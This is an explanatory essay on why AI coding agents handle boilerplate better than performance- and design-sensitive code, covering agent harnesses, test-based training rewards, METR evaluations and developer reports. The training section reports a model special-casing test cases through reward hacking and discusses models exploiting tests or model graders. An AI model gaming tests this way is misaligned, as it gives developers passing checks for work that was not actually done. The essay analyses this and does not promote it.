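# Why AI coding agents do worse on performance-sensitive and design-sensitive software than on boilerplate

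## The three kinds of work and how a coding agent does them

A coding agent is a language model that takes a request in ordinary language, then reads files, runs commands, edits code and reacts to the results in a loop until it stops. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two examples. Agents quickly write good boilerplate, which is code that follows a common pattern, needs few new decisions and is easy to check. They are less dependable on performance-sensitive code, which has to run fast or use little memory as well as give the right output, and on design-sensitive code, whose structure determines how easily later code can use, change or extend it. Much of the difference seems to come from what an agent can check for itself before it stops.

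### From a request to a merged change

For example, a company might have a web service that stores its customer records and lets staff export them as a spreadsheet. A developer wants to add a column showing the date of each customer's last order. The developer starts the agent in the service's repository, which holds the project's files and their history of changes, and types the request.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's product, describes what happens next. The program sends the model a prompt containing the request, standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one for running commands on the developer's machine. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds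 of tool calls, until the model replies with a message and no tool call.

To add the new column, the agent would first search the repository for the code that writes the export and read it. It might then write a plan. Codex gives the model a tool for keeping one, and Claude Code has a mode in which the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the source files. Next, the agent would edit the function that builds each row and run the test suite, a collection of programs that run the code and check its outputs. A typical test here would export two made-up customers and compare the file with the expected one. If the test fails because one customer has never ordered anything and the code cannot handle the missing date, the error text goes into the next prompt, and the agent revises its edit and runs the tests again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes much the same sequence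 for fixing failing tests, and adds that the user can interrupt at any point to redirect the agent.

The loop ends when the model stops calling tools, but the work may be unfinished. This is one reason teams have a person review it. The agent's edits form a patch. The developer, or the agent on the developer's behalf, submits the patch as a pull request, which asks colleagues to review it before it enters the main code. A reviewer reads the diff, a line-by-line listing of what changed, and may ask for corrections. Then someone merges the patch into the main code, which everyone else on the project builds on.

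UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, course slides from August 2026, separates two decisions that people tend to treat as one. The developer judges whether the plan describes the right change before any edits are made, and whether the change did what was intended before accepting it. The slides advise naming the evidence for acceptance at the start, "before you have a diff to like". This is easy for a new column, where the evidence is a passing test and a look at the exported file. It is much harder for a fast export or a good interface.

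### The model and the harness

The model only produces text. A separate program, called the harness, carries out the model's tool calls, including any changes to files, and gives the model its tools, instructions and limits. Claude Code is a harness, and Claude Fable 5 is one of the models that run in it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) lists the harness's main parts as the control loop, the tool interface and the management of context. Context needs managing because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session approaches this limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session can get lost this way. For example, an instruction to reuse the project's existing date formatter could be lost.

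Researchers disagree about how much the harness contributes. The UT Austin slides report that when the software company LangChain changed the harness but kept the same model, the score on 89 command-line tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5. The largest single gain came from making the agent run a check before finishing. Previously, it had reread its own code, found it satisfactory and stopped. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) gave a model a very small context window and compared two ways of managing it. Shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

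In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found weaker evidence that the choice of harness matters. They ran seven models in three production harnesses, then reran the same combinations unchanged. Switching harnesses changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one. Where the data could bound the difference between two harnesses, it was at most 2 to 5 points. One exception was OpenCode, which trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

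These results can be reconciled because the harnesses differed. Lewis worked with a small window, and LangChain started from a harness that let the agent finish without running anything. Liu and Han compared mature products, which presumably have less of either problem. So a bad harness can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent solves, while switching from one good product to another will probably change it little on average. All of these comparisons counted solved tasks, however, so it remains open whether a harness could improve the speed or structure of code more than it improves the pass rate.

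### What a correct result requires

The three kinds of work differ in what must be true for the result to count as correct. The length of a change is a poor guide to which kind it is, since boilerplate can run to thousands of lines and a performance fix may take only one.

Boilerplate must produce the right output, and there are already many examples of how to do this in the repository or elsewhere. Performance-sensitive code must also do so within a time or memory limit, on the data and machines the service actually uses. Design-sensitive code needs a structure that will suit code nobody has written yet.

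In *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, Brodsky interviewed Alex Gu, an MIT doctoral candidate and lead author of a 2025 study of these limits. Gu described design as weighing performance, memory and code quality against one another. According to the study, a slight change to one function's design can affect the rest of a codebase, and models do best on tasks that resemble their training examples. This description of the work still holds, although the models of 2025 are well out of date.

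### One export, three requests

When the agent adds another column, the passing test shows that the new column has the right values for two made-up customers and that the older columns still come out as before. The test doesn't cover cases its author did not think of, such as a date in another time zone, or settle whether "last order" means the last one placed or the last one shipped. These gaps are narrow, and a reviewer who knows the business can close most of them by reading a dozen lines.

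Even on ordinary repairs, a patch that passes a test may still be wrong. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on repair tasks. It took each patch as it stood when the agent first ran a test that passed, and checked it against hidden tests that the agent never saw. In 52% of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, and 28% of those patches failed the hidden tests. (Presumably the agent's copy did not yet include them.) When the agent had run other tests from the repository, or only a script of its own, 40% failed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) names two ways a pass can mislead. The patch may fit the particular cases in the tests and fail on others, or the testing setup may be faulty. AI companies also train models on test results, so these problems can affect what a model learns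 to write.

Now a large client with a million records signs up, and its export takes twenty minutes. The developer asks the agent to make it fast. The old test is still useful, because a pass gives some assurance that the optimization hasn't changed the output, for example by losing rows. But the test exports only two customers, which takes a few milliseconds whether the code is good or terrible, so a pass doesn't show that the code is fast.

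Someone therefore has to time the export on a million records, before and after the change, on a machine like the one the service runs on. They also have to measure memory use, because code that assembles the whole file before sending it may run fine on a developer's laptop but crash a busy server. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* says that an agent can verify its own work more easily when the checks are quantitative. Running time is quantitative, so one might expect agents to be good at performance work if someone supplies a measurement that reflects real use.

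Even when the agent measures running time accurately, nothing in its loop shows how much faster the code could be. Suppose the agent cuts the export from twenty minutes to ten. Its speedup, the running time before the change divided by the running time after it, is 2. Any test that checks only whether the code got faster will pass. But if a specialist could have cut the export to thirty seconds, a speedup of 40, the agent has missed most of the possible gain.

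**Other teams' formats.** The accounting team wants the records as XML, the analysts want a compressed format, and a partner company wants a feed in a third format. The developer asks the agent for an interface, a fixed set of functions through which each team can add its format without editing the export code. The agent has to make decisions that the request does not spell out, such as whether a format receives one record at a time or the whole list, which code handles a missing value, and what happens if a format fails halfway through a file.

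A test can confirm that the spreadsheet export still works and that a small dummy format plugs in, which shows that the interface works for its author in one case the author chose. These checks don't show whether the accounting team can add XML without first changing the interface, or whether next year's new column will require an edit in one place or in five. Those answers may come months after the merge, and until then there is no error message to put into the next prompt.

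*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark that follows software through a series of changes, compares agents' patches with human ones and describes this sort of damage. Some of the agents' patches passed the tests but put an abstraction (code that hides detail behind an interface) in the wrong place. Others suppressed a problem wholesale when a precise fix was available, or weakened an interface's guarantees to the code that relied on it. In one case the agent added a check at the wrong point in a chain of components, which stopped a value from reaching the last component and made three previously passing tests fail. The researchers chose these cases by hand, so they are good evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

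### How one kind of work turns into another

The export also shows that these classes overlap. The natural way to add the last-order column is to look up each customer's orders while writing that customer's row. This is harmless with two hundred customers, but with a million it means a million separate database queries, and last spring's boilerplate change becomes the reason the export takes twenty minutes. Whether the same code counts as correct therefore depends on the amount of data.

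Design and speed are also connected. If the interface passes every format the full customer list, the service must hold a million records in memory for each export, and no team can fix that from inside its own format. Passing one record at a time avoids the problem but makes it harder to write a format that needs totals at the top of the file. It is just as common for harder work to become boilerplate. Once the interface is sound and three teams have used it, a fourth format is boilerplate because the agent has three good examples to copy. It therefore makes more sense to classify each request in its setting than to label a feature permanently. Developers make roughly this judgment each time they choose what to hand to an agent.

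### How capable agents are in late 2026

"Less dependable" is relative to a standard that is rising fast. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, rates a model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. GPT-5 scored about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says its newest models have helped engineers with software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Agents have also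 improved at performance work. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, and those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in the full eight with the older Opus 4.6. But progress is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) found that over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks had needed at least one human intervention. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, but cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign. Between August and mid-October, the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to its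 users, where speed matters a great deal.

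## How training on tests favors code that merely passes

Coding agents tend to stop once the tests pass, and their models learned to code partly through rewards for passing tests. This training probably explains some of the slow exports and misplaced abstractions. But AI companies have published much more about how they give the rewards than about how the rewards affect the speed and structure of code, and several other explanations fit many of the same failures.

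### From a test result to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict text, including a lot of code that people wrote. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

For software, this requires tasks that a program can score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company made such tasks from GitHub, a site that hosts code repositories. It paired bug reports and feature requests with the pull requests that resolved them, and set up a working copy of each project. It kept a task only if the human patch made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. These two conditions don't measure how fast the code runs or how it is structured.

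The model then works on the task in an isolated copy of the repository, using the same kind of loop as an agent in ordinary use, and the tests run when it stops. Luo, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *DeepSWE*, an open training project, in unusual detail. An attempt earned 1 if its patch passed all the selected tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. Running time affected the reward only through this cutoff, so a patch whose tests took four minutes earned as much as one whose tests took ten seconds.

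The last step changes the model. In the method that DeepSeek used for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group. If attempt *i* earned reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It applies the same adjustment to every edit in the attempt, whether or not that edit helped the tests pass.

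OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less about their methods. In *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI said that it trained codex-1, the model behind Codex at launch, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, and that the model could keep running tests until they passed. It said the training also aimed at code close to human style and to what people prefer in pull requests, but did not explain how it scored that. Tests may therefore not have been the whole reward, even in 2025.

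### Two patches with the same reward

Suppose that, in training, a model has to fix a program that sometimes imports the same bank transaction twice. The tests import a file of twenty transactions, some repeated, and check which ones remain. The model makes eight attempts, and four pass.

One passing patch compares every transaction with every other. This takes about a millisecond for twenty transactions, but thirty seconds for a large company's yearly file, ten times as long as necessary. Another passing patch is fast because it keeps a lookup table of the transactions it has already processed. But the model didn't find the project's existing module for reading dates, so the patch includes its own ninety-line version. When a bank changes its date format next year, fixing the module won't fix the import.

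Both patches receive a reward of 1. With four passes and four failures, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so every passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1 and every failing attempt has an advantage of −1. The algorithm therefore reinforces the slow comparison and the duplicated module as strongly as it would a patch with neither fault. If the model later passes on all eight attempts, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task provides no further training signal, even if half the patches are still ten times too slow.

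A reward based only on tests therefore neither favors nor penalizes good code. It may still encourage the agent to stop early, because once a patch would pass, further edits to make it faster or tidier cannot raise the reward above 1 but could break something and lower it to 0. This argument is weaker when the agent cannot run the tests that determine its score, because further checking may then catch a real error.

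All of this is reasoning from the formula. The closest thing to direct evidence is a finding in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (2025) that the model sometimes wrote code that handled particular test cases specially instead of solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning, meaning the model had learned to collect the reward without doing the intended work. That diagnosis is credible because Anthropic could inspect the training, but special-casing a test is a different fault from solving the problem slowly. To show that test rewards cause slow or badly structured solutions, researchers would need to train the same model with different rewards and compare the code.

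### Why speed and design are harder to reward

A good test gives the same result every time, but a program's running time changes from run to run, partly because other programs are using the same machine. If the running time varies by about 10%, averaging 25 runs reduces the variation to about 2%, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. But training involves many thousands of attempts, and each would need those 25 runs. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI's training system could run more than 10,000 isolated environments at once. Putting many environments on shared machines lowers the cost of running tests, but it makes timings less reliable.

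Shypula, Madaan and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* that timings on ordinary hardware varied enough to produce spurious improvements, so they measured programs on a simulated processor instead. This makes the results repeatable, but simulating a processor is much slower than running the program on a real one.

Even with a perfect timer, someone has to decide what to time, and a reward based on twenty transactions would still miss the slow comparison. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the Gu interview, points out that speed, memory use and readability compete, and that the right balance can depend on the hardware. One of its examples is Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, which became 20 times faster through coordinated changes to several layers, including how it reclaims memory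 and when it compiles code. A reward for one patch on one workload would capture only a small part of this kind of work. The paper counts building tools to measure representative performance among the main obstacles to AI doing it.

Design poses a different problem because the harm from bad design is delayed. The duplicated date module causes no trouble until a bank changes its format, long after training has ended. A company could have other agents build on each patch and score the patch by how much difficulty they had. But it would have to guess which changes are coming, and every score would require many more attempts.

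There is also no simple rule that can replace the wait. Gu and colleagues describe the "rule of three" that engineers use, under which a developer creates a shared abstraction only after the same code has appeared three times. This rule is sensible for someone who knows the project. A grader looking at one patch can count the existing copies, but whether a third is likely depends on what the team plans to build.

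### Attempts to reward them anyway

Rewarding speed as well as correctness has worked on small programs. In *Kevin* (2025), Baronio, Marsella and colleagues trained a model to write kernels, short programs that run on a graphics processor. An incorrect kernel earned 0, and a correct one earned 0.3 plus its speedup over a reference version, so a correct kernel that ran twice as fast as the reference earned 2.3. Unlike a pass-or-fail reward, this reward keeps rising as a correct kernel gets faster. The share of correct kernels rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speed rose from about half that of the ordinary version in PyTorch, a widely used library, to 1.1 times that version's speed.

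*Afterburner* (Du et al., 2025) reports a similar result for contest-style programming problems. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct solutions from 47% to 62%, and the chance of beating human submissions on efficiency from 31% to 45%. Two other methods, which trained on examples of efficient code, stopped improving much sooner.

These experiments show that a reward can change how fast a model's code runs. But the programs were short, and each came with its own timing test. In a large repository, an agent first has to find the slow code. Timing rewards also encourage shortcuts that reduce the measured time without making the program generally faster.

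Rewards for quality have a weaker record, mainly because it is hard to tell whether they worked. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran no tests and instead rewarded a patch for how closely its text resembled the human developer's patch. The trained model solved 41% of a standard set of repair tasks. This reward might discourage the duplicated date module, since the human patch would not contain one, but it would also penalize a better design than the human's. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined tests with tools that scan code for security and maintainability defects. Correctness improved, and so did quality as those tools measure it. Such tools can find defects in the code as written, but they have no information about what the next team will need.

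A model can also grade code against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Moonshot used a similar method to train Kimi K2 on open-ended requests such as creative writing, but relied on tests for repair tasks. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues had an agent explore the repository and write a rubric for each task, which a model then used to choose among several finished patches. This beat the strongest alternative by at least 3.5 percentage points, and the rubrics flagged some problems that the tests missed. But the improvement was in the share of chosen patches that passed the tests, so it is unknown whether the chosen patches were also easier to extend.

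DeepSeek avoided using models as graders for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because a model in large-scale training may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Models can also exploit weaknesses in tests, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but developers can write more tests. If a model learns to produce code that merely looks well organized, no quick independent measure would expose it.

### Rival explanations

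Training on tests is one of five explanations that researchers and developers might give for the gap. They differ in what should fix it.

| Explanation | What the agent lacks | What we should expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Rare examples | Enough similar cases in its training data | Trouble even with simple tasks in obscure languages, but good results on well-known optimizations |
| Low-level systems | Knowledge of processors, memory and compilers | Poor graphics-processor code, but no trouble replacing a slow loop |
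| Feedback at run time | Measurements of where the program spends its time | Large gains from a profiler, without retraining, but little change in design |
| Unstated requirements | Facts about the project that nobody wrote down | Large gains from a fuller request, and similar mistakes by skilled people new to the project |
| Stopping at the first pass | A tendency to continue once the tests succeed | Unused timers, and gains from an instruction to keep going that adds no new facts |

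A shortage of examples surely matters for some work. Gu told Brodsky that uncommon languages and specialized libraries appear relatively infrequently in training data, and that models struggle more with them. But introductory textbooks teach programmers to replace a slow comparison with a lookup table, and calling an existing module is very common. The data may instead lack the search that came before the code. A repository contains the finished call to the date module, but usually no record of the developer looking for it.

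OpenAI estimated that agents completed only 25% of tasks unaided on the code that serves its models, which would fit a lack of knowledge about low-level systems. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing the other 75%, but a person may have helped them finish some of those tasks. The code is also specialized and presumably has many requirements known only inside the company, so the figure doesn't favor one explanation over another. The kernel experiment by Baronio and colleagues is evidence that lack of knowledge isn't the only cause, because it used only 180 training tasks, which seems too few to teach a model graphics programming from nothing.

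Gu's example of an unstated requirement was that a business's website probably needs to be more robust than one someone makes for fun. You can't tell from the code which kind it is. Unstated requirements best explain the problems with design. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) describes a comparison in which maintainers, the people who look after a project, rejected half of the test-passing pull requests for poor quality or broken conventions. A skilled newcomer might well break the same conventions. Unstated requirements are a weaker explanation for the slow bank import, since anyone who tried a real file would notice the delay.

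The remaining two explanations, a habit of stopping too soon and a lack of feedback, are easy to confuse. LangChain's largest gain came from making the agent run a check before finishing, with no change to the model. That fits both explanations, because the check delays stopping and also gives the agent new information. Experiments that give agents a profiler can help separate the two. If agents don't use the profiler, or use it once and stop at the first small gain, missing feedback isn't the whole problem.

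Both are versions of the idea that agents do best where success is easy to check. Easy checking could help during training, by affecting what the model learns to pursue, or during use, by affecting what the agent can find out before it stops. The distinction matters in practice because a developer can add a timer, but only an AI company can change the training.

### METR's comparison of easy and hard checks

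The November 2026 report by Kinniment and colleagues for METR is the broadest recent test of the checkability idea. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's time-horizon graph often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That prediction depends heavily on whether success at the tasks behind the graph carries over to work that is harder to score.

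Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. On the coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled humans who tried them, which is strong evidence that agents aren't simply bad at making software fast.

Other METR work supports this. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, primarily because of its performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a speed-optimization task. Anthropic supplied some of the other evidence and could edit the text, though METR approved the final version. In METR's pilot, people tried to speed up a training script with either the newer or the older model, assigned at random. The results point the same way, but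 they are weaker evidence of what an agent would do alone because the pilot measured people and models together.

The results were worse where scoring needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

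This is roughly the pattern we would expect if agents improve most on work that can be checked. That may also explain why agents can beat skilled people at optimization and still write slow exports. In an optimization task, someone has already chosen the workload, built the timer and told the agent that speed is the goal. In an ordinary repository, the agent may have to choose the workload and build the timer itself, and it may not have been told that speed matters. So performance work should improve quickly wherever a team supplies a realistic measurement. Design should improve more slowly, because no team can supply the future changes that would test it.

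The evidence for design is indirect, though, because inventing an evaluation and grading a philosophical argument are both very different from designing an interface. They also differ from coding tasks in more than how easy they are to score. For example, there are probably far fewer worked examples of evaluation design than of bug fixes, and that scarcity could explain the same results.

Comparisons with everyday work have this problem too. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, more verifiable ones. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmark scores were 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. The benchmark figures are partly extrapolated from other test scores, so the exact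 ratios deserve little weight. The gap would be hard to dismiss even if it were several times smaller. But everyday tasks are not just less verifiable; they also come with unstated requirements and unfamiliar code, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

Models' progress on hard-to-score tasks is evidence against the strongest version of the checkability explanation, that models learn only what a program can score. Either skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, or AI companies have found usable ways to reward judgment. In both cases, agents' designs should improve too, even if nobody finds a test for a good interface.

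## Choosing which tasks to hand over: what developers report

Most developers learn which tasks to give a coding agent by trying it, and their accounts agree fairly well. They say agents are quick at web pages, tests, translation between programming languages and anything the project already has an example of, but much less reliable when a task needs a new design or fast code. These accounts go out of date within months, and developers are poor judges of how much time an agent saves them. Counts of accepted pull requests are a useful check, although they cover only tasks that developers chose to give an agent.

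### Web pages, servers and infrastructure

In an undated letter, *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng ranked four kinds of work by how much agents speed them up. Front-end work, on the part of a program users see in a browser, gained the most, followed by back-end work on the server, infrastructure, and research, in that order.

Ng says agents help with front-end work because they are fluent in its popular languages and can open a page in a browser to correct what they have built. On the back end, developers have to steer the model through unusual cases, and a bug can corrupt a database so that it returns wrong answers only occasionally. Database migrations, which change how a program stores its data, have become easier but still need care because a bad one can lose data. Ng rarely trusts agents with critical decisions in infrastructure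 work, such as keeping a shop online 99.99% of the time under heavy use. Research gains least from agents because so much of it isn't coding.

These categories are broad, and results vary a lot within each one. In January 2026, iximiuz, a developer who runs a site of tutorials and practice environments for programmers, used Claude Code with Opus 4.5 to write most of about 50,000 new lines for a codebase of 100,000. A public profile page for the site's authors took a couple of prompts and perhaps 30 minutes. The private page where authors edit those profiles took most of two days. The agent's first version, about 2,000 lines long, had a security hole and lacked the duplicate-nickname check the developer had explicitly requested. One long prompt listing all the faults fixed almost none of them, but separate requests worked well.

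The same developer asked the agent to keep a row of tabs at the top of a page while the content scrolled. This front-end task sounds trivial, but the agent failed repeatedly until the developer named the mechanism to use. It then finished in minutes.

The infrastructure example is more surprising. The developer wanted the site to store files with Google's cloud service as well as its existing provider, and had fast, thorough tests for the change. Claude Code and Codex both failed after hours of work, partly because Google's service uses different names for the encryption settings. The next day, the developer asked Claude Code for a version without encryption, then had it add the encryption, and this worked. So a good test isn't always enough, even for a small, well-defined task.

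### Tests, translations and unfamiliar languages

Even developers who distrust agents often let them write tests. In the undated post *Why agents DO NOT write most of our code*, Röthlingshöfer described using Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf at Octomind, which sells automated software testing. The agents did well on unit tests (checks of one small piece of code), especially when they had existing tests to copy.

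Röthlingshöfer and a colleague then spent a week trying to build a larger feature entirely with agents. The first attempt produced 2,000 lines of code that didn't work. The code made an extra database request for every linked record, much like the slow customer export, and added two outside libraries for trivial jobs the project's own code could already do. A second attempt, limited to one part of the feature, produced another 1,200 lines of doubtful quality.

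In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 developers in the winter of 2025–26, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing agents. One engineer, who had been enthusiastic in January 2026, wrote again after features built with Claude Code twice crashed the company's product. The engineer now writes most code by hand and delegates tests and throwaway scripts. In the comments, a developer who had enjoyed using Claude Code on a new personal project reported having to redo most of its work on complicated reinsurance software. Other commenters, who were working on new projects, had no such trouble. People who write in are not a representative sample, but the difference between new and old code appears in other accounts too.

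Translating a working program into another language suits agents because the new program's output can be checked against the old one's. The programmer and blogger Willison quoted an account from Ladybird, a web browser project. Its developer used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, and required the new version's output to match the old one's byte for byte. The port came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks, and the developer estimated that it would have taken months by hand. But the developer supervised the work closely, giving the agents hundreds of small prompts and deciding what to translate and what the Rust should look like.

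When a language is new to the developer but common in the model's training data, the agent can supply the missing knowledge, although the developer may struggle to judge the result. If the language is rare, the agent may lack the knowledge too. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project* describes a version of this from early 2026, when the author used Claude Code and Codex to write a Python program that analyzed code in a special-purpose language. The agent kept guessing from the text instead of working out the code's structure, for example by treating any word shorter than three characters as a variable. When the author described a better method, the agent implemented it efficiently. The author guessed that the two-week project would have taken a month without agents.

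### A compiler written by sixteen agents

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published the most ambitious of these accounts, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini set 16 agents running Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system and passed 99% of the tests in most of the standard suites Carlini tried.

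The agents had unusually good checks. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, Carlini had GCC, a long-established free compiler, compile most of the files and the new compiler compile the rest. If the result failed, the new compiler had mishandled at least one of its files, and further splits narrowed down which. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

The agents did much less well on speed. Carlini assigned one agent to make the compiler itself faster and another to make it produce efficient programs. Even with all its optimizations on, the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC did with every optimization off. Turning off GCC's optimizations removes much of the advantage that decades of development give it over a compiler written in two weeks.

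The compiler's design was better than its speed. Carlini had specified some of the design, including an internal format that would allow several rounds of optimization. Another agent worked only on merging duplicate code. Carlini called the code reasonable but nowhere near an expert's. New features often broke old ones, and Carlini couldn't fully fix this. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, was generally impressed and called the result a "competent textbook implementation" in a review that Willison quoted. That is high praise for a compiler that a machine wrote from scratch, but compilers are among the best-documented programs. Newer models would presumably do better on both speed and design.

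### How Karpathy's reports changed

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave very different accounts of agents over about five months. In October 2025 he released nanochat, a compact program for building a small chatbot from scratch. It had about 8,000 lines, according to Gizmodo, and Karpathy had written nearly all of it by hand. In a post quoted by a Hacker News commenter, he said he had tried Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because the code was too unlike their training data.

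In late December, Karpathy posted that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and guessed that he could be ten times more powerful if he put the new tools together properly (reprinted in Weichart, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy on the Evolving Programmer Landscape*). In February he wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). By March he was saying that in December he had gone from writing 80% of his code himself to delegating 80% of it, and had hardly typed a line since (Fortune, 2026).

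The models had improved, but the tasks were also different. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes Karpathy's February example, a dashboard for analyzing video. An agent built it in 30 minutes from a request in plain English, and he said it would have taken a weekend three months earlier. A small new program made of familiar parts is much easier to delegate than nanochat.

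gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take* (2026) covers another February post, this time about nanochat itself. By that account, Karpathy still found that agents couldn't handle an open-ended request to improve it, or tasks that depended on knowing why he had written some code in a particular way. He still considered them very useful for well-defined tasks under supervision. This is a secondhand summary, so it deserves less weight than his own words. If it is accurate, the December improvement did much less for optimizing unusual code than for ordinary programming.

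In March, Willison described how Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, was already using an agent called Pi for performance work, with a plugin that kept a running record in a file. METR's later pilot on speeding up a training script suggests that Karpathy's February verdict is out of date for optimization with a clear target.

### How often maintainers accept agents' work

Most counts of agents' accepted work come from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7,156 pull requests with at least one review or comment from someone other than their creator. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used 33,596, of which 90.6% had no review comments. Both samples end in mid-2025.

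| Type of change | Reviewed pull requests, all agents (Pinna and colleagues) | Codex (Rahman and colleagues) | Copilot (Rahman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine maintenance | 84% | 84% | 44% |
| Documentation | 82% | 92% | 61% |
| New features | 66% | 81% | 38% |
| Bug fixes | 66% | 82% | 42% |
| Tests | 62% | 84% | 37% |
| Performance | 55% | 68% | 27% |

Performance changes did worst in every column. Rahman and colleagues also found this for Devin and Cursor, though only 340 of their pull requests carried the performance label. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2025) found 1,221 performance pull requests in the same data by including some labeled as features or fixes. Maintainers rejected 36.5% of these, compared with 22.7% of other changes.

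The gap with human developers is similar in more recent data. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people, covering December 2024 to June 2026. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' pull requests and 73.3% of the people's. Both groups used much the same kinds of optimization, so a preference for more unusual changes can't alone explain the agents' lower merge rate.

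One reason for the gap is that acceptance depends on factors largely unrelated to the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes by agents and found that a project's history with an agent predicted acceptance better than most features of the fix. Who could merge the change also mattered. A developer who runs Codex usually opens the pull request from a personal account and often merges it without waiting for anyone else, whereas Devin uses a bot account, so someone else has to merge its work.

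In one project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines and merged the change 14 minutes later. Across five projects, Qi and colleagues found that pull requests approved by a third party had almost equal merge rates, 95% for agents and 96% for people.

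Acceptance is also weak evidence that a change made the software faster. When Qi and colleagues rebuilt and timed 30 merged fixes, nine showed no significant gain or ran slower.

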